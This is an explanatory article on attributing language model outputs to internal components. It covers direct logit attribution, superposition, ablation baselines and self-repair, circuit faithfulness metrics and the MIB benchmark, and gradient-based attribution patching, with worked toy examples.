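# Attributing language model behaviour to internal components: gradient scores and activation dictionaries

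## What it means to credit part of a model with an output

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Attribution to internal components means estimating how much each part of the network contributed to one of those probabilities. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", and ask which of the model's internals are responsible for recalling the fact. These are hard to isolate because the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the prompt, also carry the information that the sentence is in English and states a location.

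Two families of methods help credit parts of a model with an output. Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change if a given internal value changed slightly, and use that rate to score the parts. Dictionary methods train a small extra network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few directions that people can sometimes name. Crediting internal parts differs from crediting the words of the prompt or the examples in the training data, but *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that all three rely on much the same techniques.

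### From tokens to logits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That vector is the starting value of a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Each position in the text has its own total.

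Each layer then adds to the total twice, first through an attention block and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted mixture of the vectors there, transforms it and adds the result at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the long vector, after the nonlinear function, are the neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector and adds that vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the stream.

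So the last vector in the stream is a plain sum:

final vector = token embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

The model multiplies this by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one raw score per token, the logit. Multiplication distributes over addition, so a logit is a sum too, with one term for each part:

logit(Rome) = Σ (output of the part) · (unembedding column for "Rome")

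*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls each of these terms a direct logit attribution. One can compute it for a whole MLP, an attention head or a single neuron.

Two complications limit this way of assigning credit. First, transformers rescale the stream before each block and again at the end (layer normalisation) by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the sum holds only if one treats that amount as a constant for the input at hand. Second, and more seriously, the direct term covers only a component's direct effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an indirect effect with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the mixture of the two words into a higher logit for "Prize".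 The head adds nothing to that logit directly, but the neuron could not raise it without the head's output. A score based only on direct terms would give the head no credit.

### Logits, probabilities and the quantity to explain

A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that

log p(Rome) = logit(Rome) − log Σ exp(logit)

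where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Write the same line for "Paris" and subtract, and the last term cancels:

log p(Rome) − log p(Paris) = logit(Rome) − logit(Paris)

The logit difference between two tokens is the logarithm of the odds between them, which is why *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) treats it as a measure of the model's confidence in one name over another. A single logit has no such meaning, because adding 5 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves every probability unchanged.

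The main reason not to explain the probability itself is that equal pushes inside the model change it by very unequal amounts. Suppose only two tokens are in the running and some part adds 2 to the logit difference in both of the following cases. If the favoured token starts at 50%, it rises to 88%, but if it starts at 99%, it rises only to about 99.9%. Log-probability has a milder version of the same problem because it flattens out near certainty. Going from 99% to 99.9999% changes it by only 0.01 nats (units of natural logarithm), as *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out, while the log-odds rise by about 9.2.

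Log-probability does have advantages. Training increases it, and it compares the chosen token with the entire vocabulary, so nobody has to pick a rival token. But picking a rival can also help. Ferrando and colleagues note that many tokens, some of them near-synonyms, compete for the same slot, and that a score for one token alone mixes grammar, meaning and whatever else makes the token likely. Comparing "is" with "are" after "The parent" cancels most of these other factors and leaves grammatical number.

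How the output is measured affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) overwrote MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and measured how much the recall of facts changed. The ratio used to measure how concentrated the effects were on the last token of the subject was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference, for the same model and type of intervention. Probabilities can also hide parts of the model that push an answer down. A token with an average logit and a token with a far lower one may both have a probability near zero, which is one reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models handle multiple-choice questions, reports both measures.

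### Why single neurons make awkward units

The neuron seems like the natural unit to credit because an MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neuron axes what researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. If we rotated all its vectors and undid the rotation in the weights that use them, we would have the same model in different coordinates.

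*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons track one recognisable thing, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If an attribution method shows that this neuron raised the logit of some word, the result is hard to use because it doesn't show which of the neuron's several meanings was involved.

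The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a model could give each property one of those. Any two properties would then interfere slightly, but this seldom does harm if most properties are absent most of the time.

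Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network that had to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case by hand. Two properties, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that f₁ is present, and a negative h means that f₂ is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each property is present independently in one input in a hundred, both are present in one input in ten thousand.

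Superposition in large models is less certain than its popularity suggests. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, two properties can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both properties, even though the directions do not overlap and there is no shortage of dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, and add that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. The practical problem for attribution is much the same in either case, because the property we want to credit may lie along a direction that runs across many neurons.

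### Present, able to change the output, responsible for it

A model with two numbers in it is enough to separate three questions that are easy to confuse. Let the final activation be a = (3, 1). Two tokens compete, and the weights w = (0.5, 2) are the difference between their unembedding columns. The logit difference is

a · w = 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 1.5 + 2 = 3.5

or odds of about 33 to 1. The first coordinate is three times as large as the second, but the second contributes more.

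| Score | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the activation | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient of the logit difference | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient times activation | 1.5 | 2 |
| Drop in the logit difference when the coordinate becomes zero | 1.5 | 2 |

The top row is about what is present in the activation. Presence is weak evidence of use, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) demonstrates with a small example. A network takes three numbers i, j and k and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Only i + j + k has a nonzero weight on the output. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe, which is a simple model fitted to read a property from an activation, recovers i + j perfectly from the first value, but the output would still be 9 if that value were deleted.

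*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this worry on real language models by removing a property from the representation and checking whether the model got worse at its task. According to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

The gradient measures how the output would respond if a coordinate changed. For the second coordinate it is 2 whatever that coordinate's value, so it is still 2 when the activation is (3, 0) instead of (3, 1), even though the coordinate then contributes nothing. This matters for steering, where a researcher adds a direction to an activation to alter the model's output. A change in the output shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model was already using it.

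Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same distinction using a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂. By the gradient, the second investment matters almost ten times as much as the first. But if 1,000 goes into the first and 50 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 of the final capital and the second 500. Both answers are right, but the gradient is useful for deciding where to invest the next 100, not for explaining where the final capital came from. Plain gradients do poorly at that kind of explanation even in simple regressions. In an experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), they assigned a relevance of about one to every variable with a linear effect, regardless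 of its value.

The question of what did produce the output is the hardest of the three to pin down, because "produce" implies a comparison with something. The bottom row of the table compares each coordinate with zero. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write the general form as an indirect effect, which is the output measure with the unit at its actual value minus the same measure with the unit at some alternative value, or baseline. The baseline could be zero, the unit's average, or its value on a different prompt. If a contrasting prompt gives the toy model the activation (1, 1), then against that baseline the first coordinate scores (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 and the second scores 0, since it has the same value on both prompts. This reverses the ranking obtained with the zero baseline, although the model is the same.

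The last two rows of the table agree only because the toy model is linear. In a real transformer, gradient times activation estimates the effect measured by ablation, which replaces the unit's value with the baseline and runs the rest of the model.

### Units and scores are separate choices

Any claim of credit therefore depends on which units can receive credit and how it is measured. Units include neurons, attention heads, whole layer outputs and the learned directions of a dictionary. The possible measures are those in the table above and many refinements of them. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey of the field in a similar way, covering kinds of unit in one part and methods for searching over units in another.

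A gradient is a score, while a dictionary supplies units that can be scored. The gradient can be taken with respect to a dictionary feature, meaning a learned direction together with its coefficient on the input, so "gradients versus dictionaries" conflates two separate choices. A dictionary does not by itself show which units mattered for a given output, and Mueller and colleagues class sparse autoencoders as correlational for this reason. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained their dictionaries on activations alone, with no particular task in view, and found a feature that activates on apostrophes. To learn what it did, they needed a separate test, in which they removed the feature and saw that the logit for a following "s" fell the most.

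Changing the units can move credit around even when the score remains the same. Suppose a dictionary describes the toy model's activations with the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0). Then

(3, 1) = 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 0)

The direction (1, 1) has a gradient of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and a coefficient of 1, so gradient times activation gives it 2.5. The direction (1, 0) has a gradient of 0.5 and a coefficient of 2, so it gets 1. The total is 3.5, as before. The credit was split fairly evenly in the original coordinates, 1.5 to 2, but now one direction gets more than twice as much as the other. Which description is better depends on whether the directions mean something and whether intervening on them changes the model's behaviour as predicted, which the arithmetic can't show.

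A fair comparison of components or scoring methods has to hold one fixed while varying the other. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using the same two gradient-based scores for both. They scored each component's contribution to the logit difference between singular and plural verbs in sentences where the verb must agree with its subject. Had they scored the neurons by activation size and the SAE features by gradient, it would have been unclear whether an advantage for the SAE came from its features or from the gradient.

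## How a claim of responsibility is tested

An attribution score is an estimate, so researchers check it by changing something inside the model and seeing what happens to the output. They can change one unit at a time, or propose a circuit (a subset of units, sometimes with the connections between them) and ablate everything else. Either way, they must replace the activations they remove, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement.

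### Ablating one unit

Many experiments use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the correct next word is "Mary". To test an attention head, one runs the model and records the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". One then reruns the prompt, replacing the head's output with a baseline value and letting the later layers recompute. The weights and all earlier activations stay the same. The fall in the logit difference is the head's prediction relevance.

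The simplest baseline is zero, but zeroing a head's output can do more than remove information about the prompt. If a head adds nearly the same large vector to the residual stream on every prompt, the later layers have learned to work with that vector present. Zeroing it may badly damage the prediction even though it carried no information about the prompt being tested. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set and preserves whatever all its prompts share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another prompt drawn at random.

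Activation patching compares a model's runs on two contrasting prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes a version that stores the model's activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", and then repeats the second run with one stored activation pasted in. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The reverse experiment, which pastes a Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run, can lead to a different conclusion. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris", restoring one in the Colosseum run has a large effect, but replacing one in the Eiffel Tower run has none.

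Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. One is deletion, which removes information that later layers need. The other is "spoofing", where the replacement value inserts misleading information, so that the model processes the prompt as if it were a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects the unit's importance. To reduce spoofing, they replace the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. Any constant removes all of the unit's information about the prompt, so any extra damage from another constant must come from spoofing.

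They compared the baselines on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. Damage here means how far the predictions move from the intact model's.

| Baseline | Rank correlation with contrasting-input ablation | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of damage from this baseline (median unit) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random other prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
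| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

So for a typical unit, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, a circuit has to keep more components under zero ablation to preserve the model's performance. Contrasting-input ablation is also imperfect. Someone has to design the contrast for every task, and because the replacement comes from a prompt that resembles the original, it may still contain some of the information it was meant to remove.

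### When the rest of the model compensates

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer reduced the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. We would expect a reduction at least as large as that contribution, since later layers may also rely on the ablated one. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often began to contribute more to the correct answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

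The general name for this is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

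The final layer normalisation explains part of self-repair, independently of backup heads. It divides the residual stream by an amount proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling, as a rough estimate. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, only this rescaling could respond to the ablation, yet zeroing the head sometimes raised the logit it had been supporting. The rescaling seems to be an accidental result of the arithmetic, so "repair" is a somewhat misleading word for it.

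Another mechanism is erasure. Suppose an early unit adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the early unit also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The difference between x and 0.3x is not obviously an error, because x is the unit's direct contribution and 0.3x is its net effect.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows that something similar happens constantly in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer before it. Their cosine similarity averages about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

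Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how this compensation affects circuit analysis, because a few units usually matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if ablation understated their effects by a large fraction. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline units, and on some narrow tasks the compensation may be complete. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit is irrelevant.

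### Steering as a test

Steering, like ablation, holds the prompt and the earlier activations fixed. It can help check whether we have labelled a direction correctly but, as the previous section noted, it doesn't show that the model was already using that direction.

Another problem is that steering often requires a very large change to the model's activations. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is because the next layer partly cancels the change. But a large change can take the model far outside its normal range, where its behaviour may be unpredictable.

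Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, propose a stricter version of this test for dictionary features. They remove and add features to try to turn the activation from one prompt into that of another prompt, such as one with a different name. They compare the change in behaviour with the change from swapping in the whole second activation. They also record how many features the edit used and how much of the activation it altered, because an edit that replaces everything would succeed trivially.

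### Faithfulness and completeness

Circuit tests ablate many units at once. Let m be the output measure, usually the logit difference. Write m(M) for its value in the intact model M, m(C) for its value when one ablates everything outside the circuit C, m(M∖C) for its value when one ablates the circuit itself, and m(∅) for its value when one ablates every unit. The two standard measures, as Arora and colleagues define them in their study of neuron circuits, are

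faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, since it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, since none of the behaviour remains without it. Subtracting m(∅) excludes from these scores any preference that the model would show with every unit ablated.

In the toy model from the previous section, with activation (3, 1), weights (0.5, 2) and a zero baseline, m(M) is 3.5 and m(∅) is 0. If the circuit is the second coordinate, keeping only that coordinate gives a faithfulness of 2/3.5 = 0.57, and ablating it gives a completeness of 1.5/3.5 = 0.43. The two must add up to 1 in a linear model, so completeness adds no information here. It becomes useful when parts duplicate each other. For example, if the output is the larger of two units and both equal 1, a circuit containing one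 of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But ablating it leaves the output at 1, so its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value. The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but it omits the other unit, which can produce the same output on its own.

Makelov and colleagues apply the same two tests to a dictionary as a whole. To test sufficiency, they replace an activation with the dictionary's reconstruction of it. To test necessity, they keep the error term, the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct, and replace the rest with its average. If the model still does well, the dictionary has missed something the task needs.

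### How the baseline can change the verdict

In the previous section, switching the toy model's baseline from zero to the contrasting activation (1, 1) reversed the ranking of its coordinates. The switch also reverses their ranking by faithfulness. Ablating both coordinates now gives m(∅) = 2.5. Keeping only the second coordinate also gives 2.5, because that coordinate is 1 on both prompts, so its faithfulness falls from 0.57 to 0. The first coordinate alone now has a faithfulness of 1.

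Miller and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity in the best-known circuit in the field, the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. The original study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. That study used mean ablation, treated each head as a whole and took account of which token positions the circuit used. Miller and colleagues varied these choices one by one. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token position. Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When they ablated connections at specific positions, the combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

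The percentages also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts gave substantially higher figures than dividing one average by the other.

A second experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that none of these procedures is the single right one. They used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a written program, so its algorithm was known exactly. Its task is to report what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which replaces it with an identical copy. In an earlier evaluation, three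 circuit-finding algorithms had lost marks for missing such connections, because the answer key assumed zero ablation while the algorithms used resampling. With a key that matched their ablation method, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Researchers decide whether the position signal counts as part of the task when they choose a baseline, even if they don't realize it. In IOI, zero ablation tests for everything needed to produce "Mary", including whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps the need for a name fixed and tests only how the model picks the right one.

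Claims about where a model stores facts also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* restored MLP activations in GPT-2 XL after corrupting the subject of a factual prompt. The effects showed a clear peak around layer 16 when the corruption was random noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable when the subject was swapped for another.

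### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results are hard to compare when every study picks its own baseline, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). Its four tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge dataset. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with fixed contrasting prompts, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

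One track of the benchmark tests claims about where in the model a concept is represented. In an addition problem, for example, a researcher might claim that certain features represent whether to carry a one. The test runs the model on 17 + 25 but gives those features the values they have when the model runs on 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

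The other track scores circuits. A method ranks the model's components or the connections between them, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top of that ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then plots faithfulness f against the fraction k of connections kept and takes the area under the curve:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CPR stands for integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. A companion measure, CMD (integrated circuit-model distance), is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so overshooting counts as an error and 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that also scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve.

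CPR avoids the need to choose a single circuit size, but *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes some odd properties of the measure. Logit differences have no upper limit, so f can go far above 1 at some sizes and make up for poor circuits at others. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1, but some methods in the original benchmark scored above 2, and one score was 3.20.

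The area also depends mostly on large circuits. Sizes from 50% to 100% take up half of the horizontal axis, while sizes below 1%, where a circuit might be small enough to study, take up a hundredth of it. This raises the score of a random ranking. Suppose its faithfulness stays at about 0 until the circuit includes half of the connections, then rises in a straight line to 1 when it includes all of them. The area under that line is a triangle of 0.5 × 1 / 2 = 0.25, and random rankings scored between 0.25 and 0.32.

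As a remedy, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora and colleagues) proposes a score called compactness. For each circuit size, it takes the share of prompts on which the ablated model still gives the correct token a higher logit than the rival token. This share can't exceed 1, so no circuit gains from overshooting. Compactness averages the share over the logarithm of circuit size, so going from 0.1% to 1% of the units counts as much as going from 10% to 100%.

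An invented comparison shows the difference. Ranking A gives a perfect circuit at 0.1% of the connections. Ranking B fails completely up to 5% and is perfect from 10% onwards. For simplicity, faithfulness and the share of correct choices are both 0 before success and 1 after it, and the random ranking succeeds only when it includes every connection.

| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| A, perfect from 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
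| B, perfect from 10% | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.05 |

B needs a hundred times as many connections as A, but CPR barely reflects this difference. Compactness, however, counts only which token ranks highest, so it gives no credit to a component that raises the correct token's logit without changing which token that is. The logit difference would capture this effect, so the two scores are best read together.

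### Score accuracy

A more direct check on an attribution method is to ablate units one by one and compare the measured effects with the scores. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. With n units and no ties, and with d the difference between a unit's rank by score and its rank by measured effect, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose four units have measured effects of 2.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a method gives them scores of 1.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The method ranks them first, fourth, second and third, so Σd² = 6 and ρ = 0.4. If another method produces the same ranking, the two agree perfectly, but both still have a score accuracy of only 0.4. This can easily happen with gradient methods, because many of them are variations on one calculation and share its errors. Methods can also agree about some components and disagree about others. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora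 and colleagues compared rankings on MIB and found that the weaker gradient methods clearly disagreed with the best-performing method about MLP blocks but not about attention heads, so comparing the methods on heads alone would not have revealed the problem.

Even the measured effects are sometimes misleading. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, give an example from inside an attention head, which turns a raw score for each position into weights that add up to 1. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If the first position's score is removed, its weight moves to the second, which carries the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0. The derivative of the output with respect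 to a position's score is its weight times the gap between its value and the output, which for each of the first two positions is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The gradient and the single ablations therefore both fail to show that the two scores jointly determine the output. Edin and colleagues also found this pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing the two largest scores together tended to have more effect than the two separate removals added up.

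Accurate scores therefore don't guarantee a good circuit. Mueller and colleagues ranked connections by their exact effects, measured by patching one connection at a time. On IOI in GPT-2 small this gave a nearly perfect CMD of 0.02. In Qwen 2.5 it gave 0.49, while a quick gradient approximation of the same effects reached 0.15. The exact method is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, which may account for some of the gap. But they also point to the deeper limitation that the effect of removing each connection alone may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

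## Scoring units with the gradient of the log-probability

Measuring effects by patching is slow because every unit needs its own run of the model. Gradient methods estimate all the effects from one calculation by multiplying each unit's gradient by the change an ablation would make to its activation.

### From the output back to a unit

The log-probability of a token t is its logit minus log Σ exp(logit). Its derivative with respect to the logit of a token k is

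∂ log p(t) / ∂ logit(k) = 1 − p(t) if k is t, and −p(k) otherwise

The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits is a "one-hot" vector, with 1 in the chosen token's place and 0 everywhere else, minus the vector of probabilities. If a model gives "Rome" 70%, "Paris" 20% and "London" 10%, the gradient of log p(Rome) is (0.3, −0.2, −0.1). Raising the logit for "Rome" by 0.01 raises log p(Rome) by about 0.003, and raising the logit for "Paris" by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.002. The entries add up to zero because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

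One step further back is the last vector in the residual stream. Each logit is the dot product of this vector with the token's unembedding column u, so (leaving aside the final normalisation) the gradient there is

u(t) − Σ p(k) u(k) = (1 − p(t)) × (u(t) − r)

where r is the average of the other tokens' columns, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient therefore points from the model's likely alternatives towards the chosen token, and the factor 1 − p(t) shrinks it as the model becomes more confident.

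Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training, then carries this gradient back through the layers. Suppose a block reads the stream x and adds f(x) to it. A small change in x reaches the output both along the stream itself and through the change in what the block adds, so

gradient before the block = gradient after it + Jᵀ × gradient after it

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. A neuron's own derivative is the dot product of its output vector with the gradient in the stream just after its MLP.

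The gradient therefore includes the indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, suppose the head that copies "Nobel" adds 1 to the neuron's input and the word "Peace" adds another 1. The neuron subtracts 1 from the total and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative, so here it outputs 1. Each unit of its activation adds 2 to the logit for "Prize". The derivative of that logit is 2 with respect to the neuron's activation and, through the neuron, also 2 with respect to the head's contribution. Zeroing the head would reduce the neuron's output to 0 and lower the logit by 2, as the head's derivative predicts.

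### From a slope to an estimated ablation

To turn a derivative into an attribution score, we approximate the output measure m by a straight line, the first-order Taylor expansion. If a is the unit's activation and a₀ its baseline, then

m(a) − m(a₀) ≈ (a − a₀) · ∇m(a)

The left side is the drop that an ablation would cause, and the right side is the gradient times the difference between activation and baseline. For a unit whose activation is a vector, such as a head's output, we take the dot product of the gradient and the difference. When the baseline comes from a contrasting prompt, researchers call the method attribution patching, because it approximates activation patching.

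In the toy model, the activation is (3, 1), the weights are (0.5, 2) and the logit difference is 3.5, which gives the favoured token a probability of 0.9707. With only two tokens, the log-probability gradient is 1 − p times the weights:

0.0293 × (0.5, 2) = (0.0147, 0.0586)

Multiplying the gradient by the activations gives scores of 0.044 and 0.059. Zeroing the first coordinate reduces the logit difference to 2 and lowers the log-probability by 0.097. Zeroing the second reduces the logit difference to 1.5 and lowers the log-probability by 0.172. The scores are less than half the actual drops in log-probability, and they make the two coordinates look more alike than they are.

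The gradient underestimates the ablation's effect because log-probability flattens near certainty. The gradient measures the slope at a probability of 97%, but the ablation lowers the probability to where the curve is steeper. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which the curve is flat at the input and the gradient is therefore zero. It proposes integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the input.

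The estimate also depends on whether we take the gradient at the original activation or the contrasting one. With the contrasting activation (1, 1) as baseline, ablating the first coordinate lowers the log-probability by 0.049. The gradient at the original activation predicts 0.029, and the one at the contrasting activation predicts 0.076. With the logit difference as target, both gradients give exactly 1.

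### One backward pass for every unit

Backpropagation starts from a single number and computes each layer's derivatives from those of the layer after it, so one backward pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Attribution patching needs a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as four forward passes, however many units it scores.

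GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as the gradient method. Patching its 307,200 neurons in the same way would take about 31 million passes. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole heads first and then split only the important ones by position.

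Such a fast estimate is naturally used as a filter, where every unit is scored and only those with the highest scores are patched. False positives do little harm because patching will expose them. Missed units are worse because nobody goes back to check them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways in which attribution patching produces significant numbers of these false negatives. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2.

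A slower alternative is to learn the scores by training a mask that selects which units to keep. *Matryoshka Attribution*, by Arora and colleagues, does this and leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method is closely related to the gradient estimate because its first training step gives the gradient times the difference from the baseline, computed on a partly ablated model.

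### What could change the output and what did contribute

As in the investment example, the gradient alone is the right score for choosing what to change. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested how well it predicts the effects of changes by adding random vectors to GPT-2's activations. The size of the added vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effect could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction. The gradient generally predicted the change in loss better than vector size did, especially for small vectors and in later layers.

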